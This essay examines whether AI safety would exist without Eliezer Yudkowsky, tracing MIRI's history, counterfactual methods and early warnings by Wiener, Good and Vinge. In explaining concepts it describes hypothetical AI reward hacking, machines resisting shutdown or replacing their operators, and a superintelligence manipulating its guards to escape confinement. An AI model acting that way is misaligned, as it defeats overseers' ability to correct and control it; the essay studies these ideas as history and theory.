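# Would the field of AI safety exist without Eliezer Yudkowsky?

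## What did Yudkowsky do, and what does it mean to remove him?

AI safety is the field of research, funding and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People often credit its founding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer and researcher, born in 1979, who attended neither high school nor university. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Futurists used "singularity" to mean the point at which machines become smarter than people and begin to improve themselves.

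Whether the field would exist without Yudkowsky is a counterfactual question, meaning one about what would have happened if the past had been different. Before we can argue about causes, we need to establish what he did and decide how much of it to remove.

### The basic terms

Yudkowsky has focused on the danger from superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every domain. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. For his first dozen years in the subject, Yudkowsky instead used the term "Friendly AI", which *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity. By MIRI's own account, the word "alignment" came into use more than a decade after the work began.

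The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An AI that understood chemistry better than any human chemist could aim to cure malaria or to make as much blue paint as possible, and becoming more intelligent would not by itself change its goal from making paint to curing malaria.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The paint-making AI and an AI whose only goal was to prove theorems would both do better with more electricity and computers, and would fail if someone switched them off.

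Reward hacking is scoring well on a stated objective in a way the designers did not want. A cleaning robot that earns a point for every gram of dust it picks up can earn more by emptying its bag onto the floor and picking up the same dust again. Reward hacking doesn't require superintelligence, so an engineer can run into it in an ordinary experiment.

### From hastening AI to fearing it, 1996–2003

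Yudkowsky founded the Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its purpose, as MIRI now describes it, was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In the autobiographical essay *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled that between 1996 and 2000 he wanted any superintelligence, as fast as possible, by whatever method looked likely to work. In 1999 he had in mind an open-source Manhattan Project. He thought this haste was justified because a superintelligence would probably discover any moral truths that existed, and if none existed, nothing of value was at stake. This reasoning in effect denies orthogonality and leaves no use for safety research.

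Yudkowsky began working on safety very soon after the founding. In April 2001, Declan McCullagh reported in *Making HAL Your Pal*, a profile for Wired, that the 21-year-old Yudkowsky had spent the past eight months writing an essay on what to do when computers become far smarter than people, so he must have started in about August 2000. The Institute published the essay, which is nearly the length of a book, on 15 June 2001.

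In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any design that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a design might work for a while but would then fail utterly. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could hold an advanced AI by force. One passage gives an example of instrumental convergence, in which a machine trying to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the Solar System into computing hardware and kills everyone. But Yudkowsky gave this story to an imaginary sceptic and replied that everybody who hears it recognises the behaviour as unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood human judgement might need no compromises in its design. In his table of contents, he put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving the technology up), and a plus sign beside "selective support".

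By his own later account, this only half converted him. He saw Friendly AI as a contingency plan and still meant to start programming as soon as the Institute had the money. He wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he changed his mind because of the idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He had been treating natural selection and human intelligence as opposites. Then, for a science-fiction story, he invented a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without any thinking, and this third case led him to ask what all three had in common.

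On this view, a goal is a replaceable part. One component of the system predicts which actions lead to which outcomes, and another ranks the outcomes. With a different ranking, the same system would steer toward a different future. Yudkowsky reexamined the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run. His account states both orthogonality and instrumental convergence plainly, but it dates from 2008 and cannot prove that he understood them this clearly six years earlier.

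In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the practical consequence came in late 2002, when he decided that he had to stop and say openly that he was not ready to write code. This admission meant losing a great deal of status among people who hoped to build general AI. The date is uncertain. In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to the essays, Yudkowsky and Ruby put the final step in 2003, while a reader who commented under *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought that most of the change had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said. Yudkowsky himself warned that he was unsure of the order of events, and even of the years. Records from the time firmly support an interest in safety by 2001, but the account of the deeper change in 2002 or 2003 relies on memory.

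### Essays, a forum, mathematics and a public campaign, 2004–2026

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised the aim of Friendly AI. He proposed that the machine should pursue what people would want under ideal conditions of knowledge and moral reflection, so that its programmers would not have to write down the right values themselves.

He then turned to a wider audience. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote hundreds of short essays on reasoning, morality, decision-making and AI, many of them for Overcoming Bias, a blog whose other main contributor was the economist Robin Hanson. Readers call the essays "the Sequences", and he later collected them in a book, *Rationality*. In late 2008 he and Hanson debated at length on the blog whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. In February 2009 Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, a forum whose regulars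 became the core of the rationalist community. Meanwhile the Institute ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky had started in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel.

The Institute was not obviously a success in these years. Holden Karnofsky criticised it on behalf of the charity evaluator GiveWell in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read the draft and replied that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about past organisational competence, and that the Institute had never clearly explained why the others were wrong.

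After the change of name, MIRI took up a more recognisable research programme. From 2013 to 2018 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents. It held workshops and paid for groups elsewhere to hold their own. Its publication list for 2015 and 2016 includes a paper on machine-checked proofs about a system's own reasoning and one on "quantilizers", agents that choose at random among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best. A commenter under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* had objected to this way of working in 2008, telling Yudkowsky that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and would finish after the people who were simply building. MIRI had nonetheless received over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*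 entry, from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their own programme. They tried more engineering-heavy research from 2017, but by 2020 they doubted that either MIRI or the field would succeed in time. From 2023 they put much of their effort into warning the public. In March of that year Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and said states should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. He repeated its thesis in an online debate in January 2026. *An extropian festival* (Mindplex, 2026), an account of the debate by an opponent who places himself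 in the "hardline pro-AI camp", reports that Yudkowsky described Friendly AI as a failed project because developers now build systems whose inner workings they cannot inspect.

### Five roles

Removing Yudkowsky from this history means removing someone who originated and popularised ideas, recruited people, connected founders with funders, and set the tone. Without him, other people might have filled all of these roles, or only some. The evidence that he filled them varies in quality.

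Yudkowsky's part as originator looks easy to document, since the 2001 text exists and he coined the term "Friendly AI". MIRI goes further and claims to have been the first organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem. Priority over particular ideas is harder to establish. Mindplex reported that in the 2026 debate, Yudkowsky and the futurist Anders Sandberg each thought he might have invented the subject's best-known example, the paperclip maximiser, an AI that consumes the world to make paperclips. This could be a case of multiple discovery, with each man reaching the idea independently. But both were active on the Extropians mailing list, a meeting place for futurists in the late 1990s, and one may have picked it up from the other.

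Yudkowsky popularised AI safety through his essays, the LessWrong forum, a long Harry Potter fan novel about scientific reasoning, a Time article and a bestseller. After the Time article, a reporter asked President Biden about AI safety. It is less clear how many people this work recruited. *Read the Sequences*, a post on the EA Forum, says that many people who do valuable work in effective altruism first came to it through the essays or the novel. That is an admirer's impression and not based on a count, though LessWrong clearly gave newcomers a place to go.

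Yudkowsky connected people who had money with people who had plans, and some of them went on to found or fund AI companies. He may therefore have sped up AI development as well as the work on its dangers.

Tone is the vaguest of the five, and the tone Yudkowsky set changed over time. In 2001 he was hopeful about design and hostile to regulation; by 2023 he wanted a global ban. His standard of proof stayed constant after 2002. He argued in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that even the most careful project in the world can kill everyone if its design is wrong. His opponents in the 2026 debate preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards, each covering gaps in the others. If researchers in the field had learned their standards from those opponents, they would presumably have judged their own progress more favorably.

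### Three imagined histories

"Without Yudkowsky" can mean several things. In the simplest version, he never takes up AI and becomes, say, a novelist or a programmer. Under the rule of minimal change, everything that didn't depend on his taking up AI stays the same. The Atkinses still have their interest in the future, the mailing lists still run, computers still get faster, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom still worries about human extinction. Yudkowsky's five roles are left open, as is his earlier one as a campaigner for faster AI. From here on, "without Yudkowsky" means this history. It is complicated to work out because he had dealings with the people who might have taken his place (he and Bostrom were exchanging views by 1998), and each of them has to be imagined without his influence too.

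In another version, Yudkowsky writes but founds nothing. His essays appear on somebody else's blog, so most of the ideas and much of the tone survive. But there is no Institute to employ researchers, and no Summit or LessWrong where readers can find one another. Comparing this version with what actually happened would show what his organisations added to his writing.

The most drastic version of the counterfactual removes Yudkowsky and everyone who might have made the case for AI safety in his place before AI systems became impressive. This changes many facts at once, and it tests whether the field needed any early advocate rather than whether it needed Yudkowsky in particular.

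People can argue about whether the field needed Yudkowsky without actually disagreeing, because they imagine removing him in different ways. Suppose one person says that the field depended on him because almost nobody else was working on the problem full-time in 2000, and another answers that Bostrom would have written a book about it anyway. The first is imagining a world with no early advocates and the second a world missing only one, so both may be right. A third person might say that the arguments were good enough to spread from any blog. He is imagining a world in which Yudkowsky still wrote the essays but the institutions didn't exist. Even if true, his claim doesn't apply to a world in which nobody wrote the essays.

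### What would count as the field existing?

The other half of the question, "Would the field exist?", is just as vague. It could be about whether there would be concern, in which case a few respected people saying in public that advanced AI could do enormous harm would be enough. It could be about whether there would be an organised field, with salaries, funders, conferences and a shared list of problems that a newcomer could start work on. Scattered warnings would not amount to that, even if they came from eminent people. Or it could be about whether the field would look like the present one, with its attention to extinction, ties to effective altruism, abstract theory about agents and frequent arguments on internet forums.

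The answer to the first of these could be a confident yes and the answer to the last still be no. For the organised field, when it would have appeared matters as much as whether it would have. MIRI credits the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, with making discussion of extinction risk much wider in 2023 than it had been before. But the journalists and officials who took an interest that year already had two decades of arguments to draw on, and people who could explain them. ChatGPT's effect is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a product can create concern without help from any advocate.

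## How can anyone judge a history that did not happen?

Political scientists who study a war or a revolution cannot run it again with one thing changed. Fearon observed in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that scholars with few cases routinely test a supposed cause by imagining a case without it, although nobody had worked out how reliable this is. The history of AI safety cannot be rerun either, so anyone who asks what Yudkowsky contributed has to use the same method.

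### Rules for changing one fact

In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging whether a counterfactual is plausible. The writer should state exactly which fact changes and which outcome is in question. The steps from one to the other should be consistent with each other and with the changed fact. The change should disturb as little established history as possible, which is the rule of minimal change. The steps should also fit well-supported theories and statistics, and have consequences that someone can check against other, real events.

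The rule of minimal change excludes stories in which Napoleon has missiles. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, a commentary on the six criteria, Virmajoki (2020) objects that the rule can't be universal, because even a far-fetched change may correctly show what caused what. He still accepts it as a working method, since historians have no real cases to compare with a far-fetched one. By that standard, a world in which Yudkowsky chooses another career is easier to judge than one in which AI safety has no early advocates.

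How we remove the fact also matters. Virmajoki asks what he would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have eaten bread, but if he had never gone to the shop, there would have been no bread either. He solves this by removing only the oatmeal. Similarly, we shouldn't remove Yudkowsky by supposing that the Extropians mailing list never existed, because that would also remove the place where other people discussed the same ideas.

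In another of his examples, the Soviet Union does not attack Finland in the winter of 1939. A historian can hold Finland's alliance with Germany fixed or let it disappear as a consequence, and the two assumptions lead to different questions. The same choice arises for Bostrom's exchanges with Yudkowsky, which could not have happened in a world without Yudkowsky.

Arguments about founders break the consistency requirement more often than any other. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century without railways. He supported this partly by suggesting that Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine earlier. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a theory of invention strong enough to predict cars fifty years early should also predict railways. Virmajoki thinks this standard is too strict,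 because we can stipulate that there were no railways without changing our theories of invention.

We can apply Elster's point to AI safety without settling that dispute. If someone claims that interest in AI was so strong in 2000 that another founder would have stepped forward at once, they have to explain why that interest had not already produced one.

Tetlock and Belkin also worried that every school of thought can produce counterfactuals that support it. Academics and engineers, for example, may each find it easy to imagine their own profession founding the field.

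### Causes that only change the date

A cause can be necessary for an event or only make it happen sooner. If a baker opens the first bakery in a growing town, someone else would probably have opened one within a few years without her. If a collector leaves the town his Roman coins, nobody else could have given that collection. A field of research may resemble both, in that other people might have founded it a little later, but without some of its theories and habits.

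Whether a cause looks necessary can depend on when somebody asks. Suppose, for illustration, that the field would have begun in 2012 without Yudkowsky. In 2008 it would not have existed without him, but by 2026 his effect would only have been to start it twelve years earlier. Those years could still matter a great deal, because researchers who start later have less time before AI becomes dangerous and begin with whatever AI systems exist by then.

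### Multiple discovery

The main reason to think founders are replaceable is that several people often make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. They found five men with claims to the steamboat and at least six with claims to the electric railway. They suggested that once railways and electric motors existed, somebody was bound to combine them. But they claimed that an invention becomes inevitable only when its preconditions are in place.

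The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that only discoveries made once need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, an 18th-century scientist who left many of his results unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries. This comes unusually close to a real test of what would happen without a particular discoverer, since nobody could have learned from results they had not read. Two years later Merton (1963) noted that the idea of multiple discovery had itself come up repeatedly, among scientists, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists.

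A list of multiples, which are discoveries that two or more people made independently, leaves out everything that nobody found, so even a long list doesn't show that most discoveries were inevitable. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton modeled the number of independent discoverers with a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If a discovery has μ discoverers on average, the chance that exactly k people make it is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!. When μ is 1, there is a 37% chance that nobody makes the discovery, a 37% chance that one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. If there were thousands of possible discoveries with that average, historians could list hundreds of multiples even though more than a third of the discoveries had never been made.

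Critics also object that discoveries counted as the same often differ in content. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives the example of Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, who developed calculus independently. But Newton thought in terms of quantities that change over time, while Leibniz worked with infinitely small differences and devised the notation that students still learn. Without Leibniz, calculus would still have existed, but its notation would have been different. The more loosely we describe a discovery, the more people can be said to have made it. Many people have thought of machines escaping human control, but far fewer have argued for the orthogonality thesis, and fewer still have tried to work out its consequences mathematically.

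The theory of multiple discovery also deals with discoveries and inventions, and two people can have the same idea in the same year without either of them finding a donor, renting an office and hiring staff. The theory is therefore stronger evidence that the ideas would have appeared without Yudkowsky than that an organised field would have.

### Evolution without Darwin

In *Darwin Deleted*, the historian of science Bowler (2013) applied this kind of reasoning to the best-known founder in biology. He imagines that the young Charles Darwin, seasick on HMS Beagle in 1832, is washed overboard at night. This is a small change to history, since Darwin had not yet published any of the work that made him famous, and everyone else in Victorian science is still there.

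Kohn's *The Evolution of a Theory* describes Bowler's account, in which educated scientific opinion would still have accepted by 1900, without Darwin, that living things evolve. It would not have recognised natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how they evolve, in which individuals with useful inherited traits leave more offspring. Even in the real 19th century, many biologists accepted evolution but doubted that natural selection was its main cause.

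Without Darwin, the theory of natural selection would have come later. According to New Scientist's reviewer, Bowler concluded that biology would probably have reached much the same place by today, with a theory based largely on natural selection, and that most of the major historical events of the past century would still have happened. Darwin mainly affected the timing. He brought the theory forward, but his book may have delayed the acceptance of evolution because it shocked people and divided them into camps.

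Alfred Russel Wallace is the obvious difficulty for Bowler's history, because he arrived at natural selection independently while Darwin was alive. If multiple discovery worked as simply as the lists suggest, Wallace would have taken Darwin's place and little would have changed. Bowler's history therefore depends on the assumption that Wallace's version would not have persuaded biologists by itself. This is plausible, since Wallace was a travelling specimen collector who lacked Darwin's reputation and decades of accumulated evidence. If so, a second discoverer of an idea may be unable to do the rest of the founder's work.

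Reviewers disagreed about what the exercise achieved. Mason Dentinger (2014), in *Evolving Without Darwin*, drew attention to the rival models of evolution, which would have gained more scientific and cultural power in Darwin's absence. Times Higher Education's review of *Darwin Deleted* complained that the counterfactual method can leave out the wider context. Bowler suggests that religion would have had more time to come to terms with evolution, and the reviewer replied that only religion needs that reconciliation. A historian who concentrates on one changed fact can easily neglect forces that would have operated with or without it.

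Bowler's counterfactual is also easier to judge than one about AI safety, because biologists had more than a century to test natural selection against fossils, breeding experiments and genes. This evidence would have pushed them towards the theory whoever proposed it first. Researchers have no comparable record of superintelligent machines, so a founder's assumptions can persist more easily.

### When leading scientists die early

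Sometimes a field does lose a leading researcher, and the effects can be studied. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to areas of the life sciences after such deaths. Of the 12,935 elite scientists in its initial sample, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, half of them at 61 or younger.

The economists used software that groups articles by topic to define a narrow subfield around each of these scientists' recent papers. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had led 12 papers in the previous five years, so he accounted for 12 subfields. The 452 scientists together accounted for 3,076. The economists compared these with 31,142 subfields around papers by similar scientists who had not died, matching the papers by journal, year, number of authors and citations. The two groups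 of subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused any gap that opened afterwards.

After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The total rose by about 5%, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The newcomers' work was unusually good, at least by citations. Their output of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%. Most of the newcomers came from outside the subfield and drew on ideas new to it.

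The dead scientists had apparently not kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a panel awarding government grants and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous figure. The effect was larger when the scientist had been more eminent.

These scientists had already done most of their work, so their cases don't show that a field would do as well, or better, if its leading figure had never worked in it. They left behind published results, trained students, grants and an agreed set of questions, and the average subfield already contained about 76 papers. An outsider could join it the following year, but if a founder never starts work, there may be no subfield to join.

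The newcomers did not publish more overall, so their new papers replaced work that they would have done in other subfields. Such movement depends on a large supply of trained researchers with salaries, which the life sciences had and AI safety in 2000 did not. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences that are organised differently. They add that keeping outsiders away may help a new field by letting its members build on shared assumptions.

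The study is more relevant to whether Yudkowsky discouraged other people once he had become well known. Even there the comparison is loose, because the biologists were eminent in their own profession and Yudkowsky was not. If he put academics off, the reason was probably not fear of challenging a star.

### Two calculations

We can use arithmetic to see which assumptions an answer depends on, though not to find out what would have happened. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

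Suppose there were three independent routes to an organised field, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The field fails to appear only if all three fail. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.15, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.85.

Now suppose that the routes succeed or fail together, as far as their different chances allow, perhaps because they all depend on the same few donors or on AI becoming impressive enough for people to take it seriously. The two stronger routes then either both succeed or both fail, and the weakest succeeds only when they do. The chance that the field appears is then only 0.5, the same as with a single strong route.

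The truth would probably lie between these figures. If all three routes need some shared condition with a 0.8 chance of being met, and are otherwise unrelated, the answer is about 0.74. A long list of people who might have founded the field is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, unless it is also shown that they did not all need the same condition.

If someone raised the problem in a dated text before any contact with Yudkowsky or his readers, we should give that person's route a higher chance. If the person credits Yudkowsky with the idea, we should give it a lower one. To judge how far the routes are linked, we would look for shared funders, reading and turning points. If two groups began work in different years, with different money and for different reasons, their routes are closer to independent.

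The other calculation concerns delay. Suppose that comparable founders, people able and willing to do roughly what Yudkowsky did, appear at random, on average once every ten years. The chance that at least one appears within t years is then 1 − e^(−t/10), which is 39% for five years and 63% for ten, leaving a 37% chance that none appears in a given decade.

The average wait is very hard to estimate. Seven years passed between the 1993 essay on the singularity by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the founding of the first organisation, but that single wait is statistically compatible with an average of anything from about two years to more than 250. More useful evidence would be failed attempts to start similar organisations, or people who dropped their plans on learning that the Singularity Institute existed. Either would suggest that founders were fairly common. If a careful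 search found neither, we should expect a longer wait.

The rate could also change over time. Suppose founders appear on average once every twenty years while AI is unimpressive, and once every four years after it begins to work well. If the change comes after ten years, the chance that at least one founder has appeared is 39% by then and 83% five years later. Evidence about how people reacted to real advances in AI would show whether such a jump is realistic.

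We should not add or multiply the two results, because the comparable founder in the second calculation might be one of the people whose routes we counted in the first.

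## Were the ideas already in circulation, and why had nobody built a field on them?

People had warned about intelligent machines long before Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler proposed destroying every machine before machines came to rule people. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traced such ideas from Butler to 1993 and concluded that they had grown gradually as they passed from person to person.

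AI safety researchers later went well beyond a general warning. They combined orthogonality and instrumental convergence with the claim that machines may quickly become far more capable than people, and concluded that somebody has to work out how to give a machine the right goals before it becomes too powerful to correct.

### What the early writers claimed

In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on a BBC radio discussion programme. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He did not ask what the machines would want or whether their designers could influence it.

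Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the problem of the goals given to machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in Science. He started from checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training, so a designer could already lose effective control of a machine. He then imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Decades later, researchers would call this problem reward hacking. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they cannot stop in time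 had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's machines are dangerous because they act fast and follow instructions literally. The factory's owner discovers the problem too late, but the factory does nothing to stop him from switching it off. Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves, whom masters want to be both clever and obedient, and he thought complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible. But he did not argue that a machine's goals would lead it to disobey, and he expected the human brain to remain superior at some level of reasoning for a long time. His remedy was for scientists to imagine where new techniques might lead.

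The British statistician I. J. Good contributed the idea of machines that improve themselves. In the research report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted that a good enough machine would design a better one, leading to an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. His best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

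Good did not explain why making a machine docile might be difficult. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he had assumed that machines could be given proper motives, and pointed out that a homing missile already behaves as if it had one. He noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it grow larger instead. Many safety researchers today would regard a selfish machine that keeps growing as the danger to prevent. Good hoped that the United Nations would eventually control a single such machine, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

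By 1970 Good was more worried. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he considered the suggestion that people could simply cut off the power. He answered that the machine might recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots, so its designers needed to consider its motivation. If this machine ran Wiener's bottle factory, the owner would discover the mistake after six months, but by then the people at the switch would work for the machine. That is most of the later argument, but Good still lacked the general claim that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to behave like this.

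Vernor Vinge mainly argued that precautions would fail. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He argued that locking up a superintelligence was impractical, since a mind thinking a million times faster than its guards would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. He also expected built-in rules to fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competitors would prefer the more dangerous version. He thought human extinction was possible, and that laws couldn't prevent the singularity because any country that obeyed them would fall behind.

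Vinge did not analyse how a machine's goals follow from its design. The research he proposed was on intelligence amplification, or using computers to make people more intelligent. His suggestions included chess tournaments for human-computer teams and better software for working in groups. A reader who accepted the whole essay and wanted to help might reasonably have gone to work on computer interfaces.

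The year after Vinge's essay, the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published "The First Law of Robotics", a technical paper subtitled "a call to arms". They asked how to keep a software agent from doing harm while it carried out an instruction. They proposed letting users specify conditions that the agent must not change, and others that it may change but must later restore. For example, an agent told to free disk space should not destroy files its owner wants. Weld and Etzioni were thinking of ordinary programs that do not try to outwit their users, so their method would not have contained a machine like Good's. But they had reached a safety problem through practical software engineering six years before the Institute existed.

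### How much of the argument was there?

These ideas appeared in prominent places. Wiener published in a leading scientific journal, Vinge spoke at a NASA-sponsored symposium, and both discussed earlier authors. Yet Good remarked in 1965 that it was curious how seldom people made his point about self-improving machines outside science fiction.

We can easily overestimate how much these writers had worked out, because we read them knowing the later argument. Muehlhauser credits Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1* with the idea of convergent instrumental goals, because its program tries to survive, acquires resources and fakes its own death. The term is much more recent than the novel, and a novelist can give one program these motives without realising that programs with quite different goals would share them.

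Muehlhauser's timeline is nevertheless good evidence that the ideas did not all come from Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser was a leader of Yudkowsky's Institute and had little reason to play down Yudkowsky's originality, yet he told a reader he hoped the history would reduce "unwarranted hero worship". He added that he had already met every good idea he found in the old literature somewhere else. This is consistent with later writers having absorbed what was useful in it, although they could also have thought of the same ideas independently.

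### Why the warnings led to no organisation

In 1970, Good wrote that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine justified thinking about it early. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980 and called for an association for that purpose, but did not say who should start it.

On LessWrong, one participant asked why nobody had founded AI safety between Vinge's essay and about 2000, and why the job then fell to "a bunch of kids/students". The participant had read Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* in 1994, as a first-year college student, and had begun to worry about an AI takeover, but chose cryptography on the assumption that plenty of cleverer people were already working on the problem. Yudkowsky, who also read Vinge as a teenager, decided to bring about the singularity as fast as he could.

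This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests how a widely shared worry can fail to produce any work. If a hundred readers are alarmed and each assumes that one of the others is better qualified, nobody starts. More warnings might not have helped, because they would have made it seem even more likely that someone was dealing with the problem.

Another participant in the exchange was not surprised that students founded the field. This participant argued that established researchers have absorbed the existing way of doing things and have more to lose, and that these disadvantages outweigh their expertise and resources. The participant also did not think seven years was a long time. The first participant replied that much more established people had founded cryptography, game theory, decision theory and the theory of computation, but conceded that those fields were narrow and mathematical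 when they began.

The history of these fields is more mixed than either side suggested. Modern academic cryptography owes a great deal to the work of Martin Hellman, Whitfield Diffie and Ralph Merkle at Stanford in the 1970s. Only Hellman was a professor. Merkle was a graduate student who had begun his part of the work as an undergraduate. John von Neumann was famous by the time he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their book on game theory in 1944, but he had proved the field's first major theorem in his twenties. Turing was 24 when he published the paper that did most to found the theory of computation.

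These people all had results that other mathematicians could check. A student who proves a theorem doesn't need a reputation, because a sceptical professor can go through the proof line by line. The claim that machines may one day kill everyone can't be checked that way, so listeners are more likely to judge the speaker. Cryptography also had customers. IBM was designing ciphers before the Stanford group published, whereas in 1993 no company owned a machine dangerous enough to make it pay for protection. AI safety therefore needed a founder who could do without computer scientists' approval and a donor who didn't require it. This made an outsider more likely, though it did not have to be Yudkowsky.

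The early writers' beliefs explain why they didn't build a field at least as well as their age or status does. Turing died in 1954 and Wiener in 1964, when computers were still very limited. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, a belief that gives a strong reason to hurry. An article on Gizmodo points out that people usually leave out this sentence when they quote him. Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the singularity or confine its products. In his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he still described the singularity as the most likely non-disastrous future.

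Vinge had a professorship, readers and a route to the people who later founded the field, but he didn't treat the subject as a problem he could solve. Lack of contact does not explain his absence very well. The participant who raised the puzzle believed that Vinge had stayed off the early mailing lists altogether, but Robin Hanson organised a discussion of his ideas on the Extropians list in September 1998 and forwarded his reply. Yudkowsky and Bostrom took part. Vinge wrote that he liked to speculate about the world after the singularity, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Hanson complained that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his more dramatic opinions.

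Yudkowsky didn't found his organisation to solve that problem either. It became the first safety organisation when he changed his mind, after he had already secured funding for a more hopeful project. Its origin therefore looks partly accidental. Another founder might have had to persuade donors to fund work on a danger from the start, which would probably have been harder.

### The "null string"

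Yudkowsky has made a much stronger claim about his own role. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone, he wrote that he had worked them out "using the null string as input" (in programming, a null string is text with no characters). He meant that nobody had needed to argue him into noticing the danger, and he doubted that people who had waited for a persuasive argument would do good alignment research.

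Yudkowsky also inferred that only he could write such a list, since nobody else had. Others had about five years to do it while he was busy with other things, yet he was still the one writing it up twenty-one years after he entered the subject. He allowed that somebody else might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it down comprehensibly.

Taken literally, the null-string claim is false, since Yudkowsky had read Vinge. A weaker version, that he reached his main conclusions through his own reasoning and not because somebody worried about AI persuaded him, agrees with his recollections from 2008. A critic on LessWrong claimed instead that Yudkowsky saw the importance of alignment only after arguing online with people such as Bostrom. The critic added that a group might work out the danger together without any one member having done so alone. The surviving accounts don't show how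 much those arguments contributed, but they give no reason to think Yudkowsky worked in isolation.

A defender of Yudkowsky replied that his reasoning was still sound as evidence about the world. Dozens of people could have found the argument independently, or researchers could already have been discussing all its basic concepts in the 1960s. Neither happened, which the defender took as evidence that people who find the argument independently are rare. The defender gave Bostrom partial credit for early independent worries, named Wiener and Good as other independent thinkers, and accepted that the test was unfair to anyone who came across Yudkowsky's essays as soon as they heard of AI.

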